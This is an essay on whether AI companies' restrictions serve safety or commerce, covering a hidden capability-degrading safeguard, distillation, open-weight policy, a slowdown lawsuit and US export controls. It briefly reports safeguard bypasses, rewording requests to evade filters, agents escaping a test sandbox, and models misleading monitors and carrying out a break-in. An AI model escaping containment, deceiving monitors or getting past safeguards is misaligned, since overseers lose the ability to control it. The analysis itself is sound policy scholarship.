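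Suppose a restriction would do a company 10 units of harm through lost sales and irritated users. The company adopts it if the value it places on preventing the danger, plus the money it gains by holding back competitors, is more than 10.

| Value placed on safety | Commercial gain | Would it restrict without the gain? | Would it restrict without the danger? | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | Yes | No | Safety is enough |
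| 12 | 11 | Yes | Yes | Either is enough |
| 7 | 5 | No | No | It needs both |
| 0 | 12 | No | Yes | Pretext, if it cites safety |

All four companies could publish the same announcement. Only the last would be offering a pretext, though the second and third would be leaving something out if they mentioned only safety.

Mixed motives can also make a rule broader. A company might decide topic by topic what to block, and for one topic the drawbacks of blocking might be 6 and the safety benefit only 4. Safety alone would leave that topic open, but a commercial gain of 3 raises the total benefit to 7, so the company blocks it. The company can therefore block more than the danger justifies even if it believes everything it says about the danger.

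### Bootleggers and Baptists

The best-known account of rules that serve both principle and profit is *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by the economist Bruce Yandle. His example is a ban on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported it because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was wrong, and bootleggers supported it because it closed their legal competitors for a day. Lee, in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*, explains that the bootleggers' financial interest might not have been enough to get a ban passed without the Baptists' moral case.

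Yandle wrote that one thing industry and labour want from regulators is protection from competition, and that a carefully built regulation can provide it while citizens believe that it serves only the public (quoted in Cafe Hayek, 2025). In a later essay, *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, he called his theory "crude" but noted that scholars had applied it to subjects as different as antitrust law and the North American trade agreement.

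Baptists and bootleggers want the same thing only up to a point, so the theory gives a reason to look at the details of a rule. Baptists, unlike bootleggers, would also want the police to shut down illegal stills. A Sunday ban with no action against moonshine would therefore look more like a rule shaped by bootleggers. The theory does not imply that the Baptists were insincere or wrong about drink.

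Yandle's allies were separate people with separate motives, but the same executives at an AI company may both fear a catastrophe and want to stay ahead of their rivals.

### The hidden safeguard on AI development

Besides its filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, Fable 5 had a safeguard that applied to "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. Anthropic did not mention this safeguard in its launch announcement, but it appeared on page 13 of the 319-page system card.

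The company gave two related reasons in the card. It was concerned about speeding up AI development in general, though it was unsure how severe that risk was. In particular, it worried about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without equally good safeguards. It added that using Claude to develop competing models already broke its terms of service, and that a technical safeguard would avoid helping those most willing to break those terms.

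The safeguard covered work such as building the systems that prepare data for a model's first stage of training, spreading training across many machines, and designing chips for machine learning. Unlike the other safeguards, it did not pass requests to a weaker model. According to the original wording, which Willison (2026) quotes in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness without telling the user. The company listed three possible methods:

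- changing the user's request before the model processes it;
- applying steering vectors, which push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction;
- retraining a small part of the model to make it perform differently.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those few organisations could still be large. Suppose 10,000 organisations each send 1,000 requests a day, or 10 million in total. The safeguard would weaken 3,000 answers. If all of them went to 10 organisations (0.1% of the total), those organisations would get deliberately weakened answers to 30% of their requests. AI developers probably send more requests than the average customer, which would lower that share, but they would not know which answers to distrust.

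Objections began within hours. Late the following evening, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible (Understanding AI, *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*). A spokesperson apologised and told Fortune that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

Anthropic explained the trade-off in a statement that Simon Willison (2026) reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making it robust enough takes time. With a hidden one, it could target requests more narrowly and release the model sooner, with very few false positives. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes. If users see a notice at every fallback, someone trying to get round the filter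 can reword a request until the notice stops appearing. Preventing this requires a wider safety margin, which isn't needed if the person never learns which answers are weaker. Anthropic therefore warned that users might see more false positives after the switch to a visible safeguard.

Anthropic (2026) kept the restriction when it revised the system card on 11 June. Under the revised card, flagged requests get the same visible fallback or refusal as biology requests. The revised passage still describes the target as narrow but no longer gives an estimate of how much traffic the restriction affects.

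By then a company spokesperson was also giving another reason, reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which was that the safeguards protected the lead of the United States and its allies in advanced chips and the software that runs them, for example by not helping adversaries optimise their own chips. Preventing a rival country from catching up is a different aim from preventing careless AI development, although the same filter can serve both.

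### Two objections and a partial defence

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its cyber and biology filters, even if they were frustrating. He objected to the hidden safeguard on AI research because the company had treated that subject differently. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he asked why Anthropic had not used a classifier to downgrade AI research requests, and described the release as reasonable safety policies mixed with "quietly rolled-out market entrenchment tactics". He also argued that researchers outside the leading companies help keep AI safe by understanding it, so weakening their tools also makes AI less safe. After Anthropic made the safeguard visible, Lambert added a note that this had addressed a key concern.

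Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while withholding that help from others, so the most advanced models would keep improving and the company's power would grow. He proposed instead that the company with the top-ranked model agree not to use it for frontier development, and that everyone else be allowed to. By definition, he wrote, the frontier would then not advance.

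Howard's proposal would slow the leader but not necessarily stop the frontier from advancing. A rival only slightly behind could overtake the leader by using its model. The rival would then have to stop, and the former leader could start again. The proposal would also help developers with poor safeguards the most, which is what Anthropic said it feared. Howard's stronger point is that Anthropic's own research also speeds up AI development.

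Zvi Mowshowitz defended the restriction but not the secrecy. He thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons, whether commercial, safety-related or both, to keep competitors from building frontier models with Fable, but he faulted the company for presenting the measure purely as safety. He accepted that Anthropic had hidden the safeguard to affect as few people as possible. But the secrecy made many more people suspicious than the safeguard would have affected, because anyone who got an odd answer about machine learning could wonder whether it was deliberate. He judged that an open downgrade affecting ten times as many requests would have done less damage.

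### Three tests for pretext

Nobody outside a company can observe its motives, but outsiders can ask questions whose answers should differ between a sincere restrictor and one using a pretext:

1. **Self-binding.** Does the company follow the rule itself?
2. **Lost benefit.** Would it keep the rule if the rule no longer helped its business?
3. **Narrower option.** Did it refuse a rule that covered less and worked as well?

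Anthropic did not apply the restrictions to itself. The system card describes extensive internal use of the model before release, including comparisons with Anthropic's own research staff. How much this exemption matters depends on which of Anthropic's reasons for the restrictions one considers. If the danger is that AI development is moving too fast, Anthropic's research adds to it, so the exemption needs explaining and counts against this reason. If the danger is developers with weak safeguards, a company that believes its own are good can consistently exempt itself, so the exemption is inconclusive.

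The company's other findings make the first reason look even weaker. Anthropic concluded in the same card that the model was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, and that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. A model that falls short of those thresholds can still help a rival, but the danger from that help is less certain.

The lost-benefit test is hypothetical, so the nearest available evidence comes from cases where danger and competition do not coincide. A rival with excellent safeguards competes with Anthropic without posing the danger that the company described. Anthropic's terms still forbid that rival from using Claude to build a competing model, which suggests that commercial interest is enough for a ban in such a case. A hostile government designing chips for its own use is hardly competing for Anthropic's customers, yet the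 company said it wanted to block such chips. Neither commerce nor safety explains both cases, so mixed motives fit the evidence better than pure pretext. The test cannot settle whether the company would have built the safeguard for safety alone.

The visible classifier Lambert asked about is more honest but no narrower, and by Anthropic's account it blocks more harmless work, so it isn't a narrower option that Anthropic refused. Anthropic also adopted one within two days of being criticised, which a company determined to sabotage its rivals in secret would have resisted. A better candidate for a narrower option is access for developers whose safeguards somebody has checked. At launch Anthropic announced plans for trusted access in cybersecurity and biology but none for AI development. Such a scheme might not work as well for AI development, because a rival would have to let someone inspect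 its safeguards and then be trusted to keep them. Without evidence on whether it would work, the narrower-option test does not settle the matter either.

### The distillation classifier

Fable 5's safeguard against distillation was visible from the start. Anthropic justified it in the launch announcement by saying that developers in authoritarian countries had tried to extract Claude's abilities on a large scale to train competing models, and that somebody could then release models nearly as capable without adequate safeguards. In February, the company had accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026).

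Commercial and safety interests coincide almost completely here, which makes the tests harder to use. Each copy that the classifier prevents would be both a model without Anthropic's safeguards and a cheaper competitor. Critics point out that Anthropic trained Claude on other people's copyrighted text, and they accuse it of objecting to copying only when it is the one copied. This charge of inconsistency works well against anyone who calls distillation theft, as US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did. It does not work against the reason Anthropic gave at launch, which concerned dangerous abilities spreading without safeguards, because copying a novel does not spread an ability such as attacking a power grid.

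One way to apply the lost-benefit test is to consider whether Anthropic would let a careful American competitor distil Claude. Its ban on building competing models suggests it would not. That shows a commercial motive, but the safety motive could also be real. On narrower options, Lambert hypothesised that companies could not fully prevent distillation without making their models less capable and therefore less profitable, and he asked Anthropic to publish more about how the copying happens. If he is right, Anthropic has accepted some distillation to protect its product, as one would expect from a company that cares about both safety and profit.

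### The dispute over open-weight models

In July 2026 the argument moved from Anthropic's own product to public policy. Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify it. It came close to the best American models, and reports followed that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both been warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) noted that companies selling closed models stood to benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones. In Yandle's terms, David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was calling the companies bootleggers. He and other critics said such scrutiny could become regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest firms by making it harder for others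 to release models.

On 24 July, Nvidia led a group of companies in publishing *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weights models. PPC Land counted 77 organisations among the signatories. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late. Anthropic did not sign, and on 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a statement saying the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

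In that Anthropic statement, Amodei's main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. His second was that people would misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, a risk he thought open weights could add to because nobody can withdraw them or monitor their use. He wanted the government to keep advanced chips from China, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He wrote that a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition but would do nothing about attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

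Techdirt (2026) argued that his proposal on distillation revealed a commercial motive. It reasoned that if a test can catch a dangerous ability however a model acquired it, acting against distillation adds nothing to safety and only handicaps cheaper competitors. It accepted that safety testing is important but warned that compulsory tests could become paperwork that only the largest companies can afford.

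Anthropic's position on testing does well on the self-binding test, because its own models would have to pass the required tests and Amodei favoured exempting less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. The company had also endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions. Self-binding does not rule out a commercial advantage, since a large company can afford tests more easily than a small one, but Anthropic was asking for stricter rules than its closest competitor wanted.

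Amodei's opposition to a ban is also some evidence on the lost-benefit test, because a ban would have protected his sales most directly. The evidence is modest, since opposing an unpopular ban did him little harm and action against distillation would bring some of the same protection.

In its objection, Techdirt proposes a narrower option, testing alone. This would be as good only if it reached the distilled models. Amodei himself wrote that tests would have to be global to be effective, with even the Chinese government taking part. Until testing is global, a developer outside American law could distil a model and release it untested. Tests also would not address his main fear, because a hostile state's model could pass every test for biological hazards and the state could still use it for surveillance.

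The law firm Mishcon de Reya made a better objection to that main fear. Anthropic sells models to the American government, the firm argued, so Anthropic's argument is that capability is dangerous in the wrong state's hands, which may be good American policy but "is not a safety argument". That is a fair complaint about calling the argument one about safety, but it isn't evidence of pretext, since Amodei stated the geopolitical aim openly and put it first.

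Both sides had commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models as well as to the companies that build closed ones, so it had a financial reason to oppose restrictions. If a financial stake discredited an argument, it would discredit the letter as much as Anthropic's reply.

### The lawsuit over a slowdown

On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for AI companies to cooperate in slowing development to improve safety. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers.

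In *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Huamani (2026) reports on plaintiffs who argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would reduce the value of what subscribers pay for. The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing among themselves to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down by itself, asking the government for regulation or seeking an exemption from antitrust law.

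The case exposes a weakness in the self-binding test. Companies that agree to slow down bind themselves, but so do cartel members who agree to produce less. Suppose two companies each earn 2 if both race to build better models and 5 if both slow down, because they save the cost of racing and keep their customers. If only one slows down, it earns 0 and the other earns 8. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so without an agreement both race and earn 2 each. An agreement to slow down would raise their earnings to 5 each.

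Two companies that cared only about safety could be in the same position, each wanting to slow down but seeing little point while the other raced ahead. In a July statement that the plaintiffs cite, employees of several AI companies described an "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Either motive could therefore explain the wish for an agreement.

Actions that companies take alone are more informative, because a company that slows down by itself risks losing customers. OpenAI had paused training twice by late September after its agents escaped from a secure test environment, according to a Fortune headline that appeared alongside *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Such a pause also benefits the company by reducing the risk of lawsuits and bad publicity, but it is hard to explain as collusion.

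Amodei had asked the government to mediate or to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the companies need not wait for an exemption or legislation to begin. Asking for a limited waiver suits a sincere motive better than a wish to divide up a market, but Senator Josh Hawley feared that any exemption would let the companies collude, and said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. President Trump, by contrast, could not see why the companies would want regulation that he thought would bankrupt them.

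The plaintiffs' complaint rests on how an agreement affected subscribers, so they do not need to prove that anyone was lying about the danger. They also have to show that four executives who publicly endorsed an idea had agreed to act on it.

### Keeping the strongest models inside

In November the question became whether companies should release their best models at all. Mills (2026), drawing on more than two dozen sources, reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

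Commercial interest can favor either releasing a model or withholding it. A company that withholds a model loses sales, and the employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would put profit first by releasing too much. But the company also keeps exclusive use of the model for research. Withholding could even be very profitable under one possible arrangement Mills describes, in which outsiders would get products for business, science and mathematics while the models stayed inside the companies.

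An internal-only rule restricts everyone except the company that makes it, so it necessarily fails the self-binding test. Whether this is suspicious depends on the danger. Keeping a model inside the company helps if outsiders might use it to attack a hospital's computers, but helps much less if the company cannot control the model. Mills's sources described internal models that had hidden their reasoning or given monitors a misleading account of it, and unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face break-in in July. An Anthropic spokesperson conceded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and had delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security.

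Neither company has announced an internal-only policy. If one does and cites loss of control, outsiders could look at how much the company still uses the model for its own research. Heavy use would be hard to reconcile with a concern about losing control. Stopping training altogether, as some employees want, would be much more consistent with that concern.

### Does a selfish motive make the reason false?

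Anthropic would profit from blocking a badly safeguarded rival, but that does not reduce the risk the rival poses. Similarly, a locksmith who earns money by replacing locks may be right that yours is broken, and you can check by trying the door. Techdirt accused Anthropic of using alarm as marketing, but acknowledged that there might be some truth in the alarm.

An expert's motive matters more when you cannot check their warnings yourself. Suppose 30 of 100 possible dangers are real, and an expert warns about 27 of those 30. An expert with nothing to gain might also warn about 7 of the 70 false ones, so their warnings would be right 27 times out of 34, or about 79% of the time. An expert who profits from warnings might warn about the same 27 real dangers and 42 of the false ones, and would be right only 27 times out of 69, or about 39% of the time.

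Even the self-interested warning raises the chance that a danger is real, from 30% to 39%. It would be worthless only if the expert warned equally often about real and false dangers. Someone who hears such a warning should trust it less, but should not conclude that the danger is false, and should look for evidence from people who do not share the expert's interest. A warning that costs the speaker money deserves more trust, which is why Anthropic's biology block is better evidence of real concern than its safeguard on AI development.

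Motive also affects whether a company is likely to lift a restriction later. A company worried about danger has a reason to lift it when the danger passes or when it can target the restriction more precisely, while a company worried about competition has a reason to keep it as long as the competitor remains and to find new justifications when the old ones weaken. Anthropic's addition of a national-security reason in June could be an early example of finding a new justification, or it could be a fuller account of what the company had meant all along.

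## Security powers used on AI models

Unlike a company that writes its own filter and can choose what to block, a government acting within hours usually has to use a power that legislators wrote for something else. Such a power applies to set categories, such as exports, foreign persons or suppliers, so the restriction covers the whole category even if the concern was much narrower.

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department was worried about a weakness in one AI model's safeguards. It used its power over exports, and for two weeks nobody outside Anthropic could use the company's two most capable models.

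### The order of 12 June and its withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave the less restricted Mythos 5 to a few partners. A person close to the company, quoted in iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, said the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved the release. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic later acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them.

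An official told Axios that the administration tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026)). At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties (News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026)). The order applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. That night, Anthropic switched off both models for all customers, including Americans.

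Lutnick partly relaxed the order on 26 June. A second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. Fable 5 stayed under the full restriction. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but Commerce knew who would be using it, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

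On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls, and public access returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The company said researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had tested the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had also promised to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity and work with it on standards for future releases.

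Some of the restriction remained after the order was withdrawn. Anthropic admitted that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The withdrawal letter also allowed the licence requirement to be reimposed if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. It set no criteria for doing so and provided no hearing or appeal, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by Spencer Fane, a law firm that had represented a customer suing over the order.

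### Two legal grounds and where they stop

Lutnick's first letter was an "is-informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the draft and public comments that normally precede a regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) mentions letters to the chipmaker Nvidia as recently as 2025. The Just Security article says that using a letter was not new, but that the breadth of this one was unprecedented.

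The letter relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users, or be put to military-intelligence use, in certain countries, including China and Russia. A provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

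Four imaginary users show how far the order, and then the shutdown, went beyond the danger described in the military-intelligence provision.

| User | Covered by the military-intelligence provision? | Covered by the order? | Lost access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian military-intelligence officer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Canadian programmer in Toronto | Only if access might be diverted to such an officer | Yes | Yes |
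| British researcher in San Francisco on a work visa | Only if access might be diverted to such an officer | Yes | Yes |
| American teacher in Ohio | No | No | Yes |

The risk of diversion is the best argument for including Canadians and Britons in the restriction. Someone in Toronto could lend an account to a Russian officer or pass on the model's answers, and Anthropic might never find out. But a teacher in Ohio could do the same, and nearly anything a company sells online could be diverted too. If the possibility of diversion is enough, the list of countries in the provision no longer limits anything. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called the choice of provision odd for that reason, and noted that the letter never explained which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown found a factual basis for the danger in the models' reported hacking abilities,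 but knew of no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person.

The emerging-technology provision suits a worldwide order better, but it may not allow one so quickly. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the Act requires for identifying an emerging technology. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, said at a July hearing that there had been no interagency review and that is-informed letters did not need one. His answer covers the letters but not the members' question about emerging technologies. On the members' reading, the department relied on one provision to act quickly and on the other to act worldwide,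 although neither allowed both.

Both grounds also depend on an unsettled point, which is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Export law does treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. But someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives only an answer. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separated three things the department might be controlling:

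- the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model and let anyone with enough computing power run a copy;
- particular dangerous answers, such as information needed for a cyberattack;
- any access to the running model.

Export law applies most clearly to a model's weights, but the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer asks a question, so controlling them would have affected some of Anthropic's employees and hardly any users. Controlling dangerous answers is arguably lawful too. The order went further than either of these and covered all access. But the Bureau of Industry and Security had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using ordinary software remotely in the cloud is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that many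 legislators thought it had none.

The government could answer that a model is different because a foreign developer can use distillation to train a copy, so access could eventually amount to a transfer of the technology. Harvard Law Review's essay counters that the rules on deemed exports expressly exclude the version of a program that runs on a computer, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein still considered the legal framework "facially plausible" and much sounder than the Pentagon's case against Anthropic.

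No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, which was building Fable 5 into software for managing legal cases, sued the government in Washington and asked a judge to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion argued that no statute the government could plausibly cite authorized the order. It dropped the suit after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The department could therefore try the same approach again.

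### What the government feared

Officials gave the press somewhat different reasons from those in the letter. One told Axios that the claimed bypass had alarmed the administration, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He also said that Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the government had imposed the controls reluctantly, as a last resort.

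Foreign military intelligence is only part of that danger. An American criminal could use the same bypass to attack an American hospital, and the order didn't restrict his access to Fable 5. The order was therefore broader than the letter's reason justified, yet too narrow to address the danger officials described to reporters. Officials had first asked for a pause, which would have stopped everyone from using the model, but the law they then used covers only foreigners. This is what one would expect if they wanted the model offline and used the closest power they had, though it doesn't prove that they did.

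Anthropic replied that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. It argued that no leading developer could release a new model if the same standard applied to everyone. After two weeks of testing, Anthropic said that every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company.

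Anthropic had an obvious interest in downplaying the problem, but it named the models it had tested, so others could check the comparison. The comparison shows that blocking those particular answers from Fable 5 would protect nobody, though the next bypass could be more harmful. Anthropic described the model underneath the safeguards as better than any other at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so a weakness in the safeguards mattered more than it would have in an ordinary model. The government could reasonably treat a minor bypass as a warning, which justifies urgent testing and perhaps a short pause, but it is weak evidence that every foreigner poses a threat.

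Anthropic's earlier warnings also made the order easier to defend. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, who said that if "you describe your product as a munition in every press release," a government will eventually believe you.

### Over-compliance

The American teacher in the table lost access even though the order did not apply to her. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it could obey only by restricting more people than the order covered. This is over-compliance, which happens when exact compliance is difficult or impossible. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* likewise notes that the directive itself "did not order a general public shutdown".

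A company may over-comply without being especially timid. Suppose that an AI service has 100,000 users in the United States, of whom 10,000 are foreign nationals covered by an order. The other 90,000 will bring in $50 each while the order lasts, or $4.5 million. The company could ask users to declare their nationality, but 5% of the foreign nationals would get through. If each of those 500 people costs the company an average of $10,000 in penalties, staying open costs

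500 × $10,000 = $5 million,

so it is cheaper to shut down. With a better check that misses only 1%, the penalties fall to $1 million and the company keeps serving Americans. A government can get the same result by promising not to punish honest mistakes. The threat of prison pushes the other way, because executives cannot treat it as a business expense.

Anthropic had even less flexibility than the company in this example. According to Spencer Fane, it had roughly 90 minutes to comply. More time might have helped, but Anthropic didn't restore Fable 5 to Americans in the following 18 days, perhaps because a good nationality check takes longer to build or because it expected the order to end soon. The letter of 26 June avoided the need for a nationality check by listing organisations and including their foreign staff. Anthropic can check an account's organisation much more easily than a user's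 citizenship.

Legion's case contains both kinds of reach. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* explains that Legion employed Canadian developers who worked from Canada, and the order itself barred them. Any American colleagues lost access only because of the shutdown. In its complaint, Legion treated both losses as a single injury and blamed the government for all of it, stating that Anthropic "took no independent action". That is fair, since a government should expect imprecise compliance with an order that is impossible to follow precisely. But the distinction between the order and the shutdown affects the remedy. If a court had limited the order to Russia and China, the Canadians would have regained access only if Anthropic could tell them apart from Russians.

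With the June order, the department stretched an old power suddenly and in secret. The government kept its letter private, and the public learned of it from Anthropic. The order doesn't meet Koops's definition of function creep, which requires a change to be hard to notice, because millions of users noticed this one the same evening. If access counts as an export, the department could defensibly have read the regulations as covering access by users linked to Russian or Chinese military intelligence. The military-intelligence provision is much harder to apply to the rest of the world.

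### The Pentagon's supply-chain label

Anthropic was already fighting another security measure. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two sides then disagreed over its terms. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label no American company had received before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

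The Pentagon could have just ended the contract, but the designation also restricted defence contractors' use of Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the restriction sound even broader when he announced that companies using Anthropic's models could no longer do business with the department (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Such an announcement encourages over-compliance. A firm that makes both radar and lawnmowers might stop using Claude in its lawnmower division, where no military secrets are at stake, to avoid a dispute with its largest customer.

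There were in fact two designations under two statutes, so Anthropic (2026) had to challenge them in two courts, and the courts disagreed:

- In San Francisco, a federal judge blocked one designation provisionally in March and ruled against it in August. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), describes that ruling as a finding of unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.
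- In Washington, a federal appeals court upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had enough grounds to see a national-security risk in continuing to build Claude into its systems (Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026)).

Because the statutes differ, both rulings can stand, and the Pentagon needs only one valid designation to keep Claude out. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). On 20 November, with the petition still pending, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.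 Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon argued in court, and the majority accepted, that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models is itself a risk. A general has good reason to worry that a supplier might change how its software behaves. But any company that updates its AI model has that ability, and the Pentagon applied the label to the one that had refused its terms. The Pentagon could reply that the refusal turned a theoretical risk into a real one. Even so, the right response to that danger seems to be a different supplier and a clause in the contract, not a label. The Yale Journal on Regulation noted after the hearing that the appeals judges had asked whether the Pentagon had less intrusive ways to end the relationship.

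The Pentagon acted publicly and Anthropic objected at once, so this was not function creep either. The dispute is over whether the designation was a reasonable reading of an old power or a pretext for punishment, and judges have so far supported both views. The technology trade group CCIA argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling itself expanded the kinds of conduct that count as a supply-chain risk. If CCIA is right, the definition has widened through interpretation, and a supplier that rejects a government's terms risks more than losing the sale.

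### The November rule on rented chips

The Commerce Department was more careful with remote access to computing power. Chinese developers had been using advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The November rule is meant to close that gap by requiring a licence for chips in data centres that supply "significant" computing power to such companies.

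According to Morrison Foerster, the rule's licence requirement applies to the chips. This makes the rule legally safer than the June order. Chips are physical goods that the department has controlled for years, so it can ask who will use them without claiming that renting time on a computer is an export. The rule still achieves much of what the Remote Access Security Act was meant to allow, and members of Congress who thought the department needed new powers may feel that the department has bypassed them.

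The rule is also a closer fit for its stated purpose of stopping evasion, because the remote-access provision covers companies based in the countries the department worries about. A data-centre operator has far fewer customers than a chatbot and signs contracts with them, so it can find out where they are headquartered. Some over-compliance is still likely. For example, an operator in Malaysia unsure how much computing power counts as "significant" may turn away a small Chinese games studio.

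The November rule was an open extension, but its openness was limited because it was an interim final rule, which normally takes effect before officials have dealt with public comments. It is also a fairly reasonable reading of the power to control chips, at least where it targets evasion. The added licences for chips going to countries such as Brazil rest on a separate fear of diversion and have more in common with the June order.

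### Rules against speed

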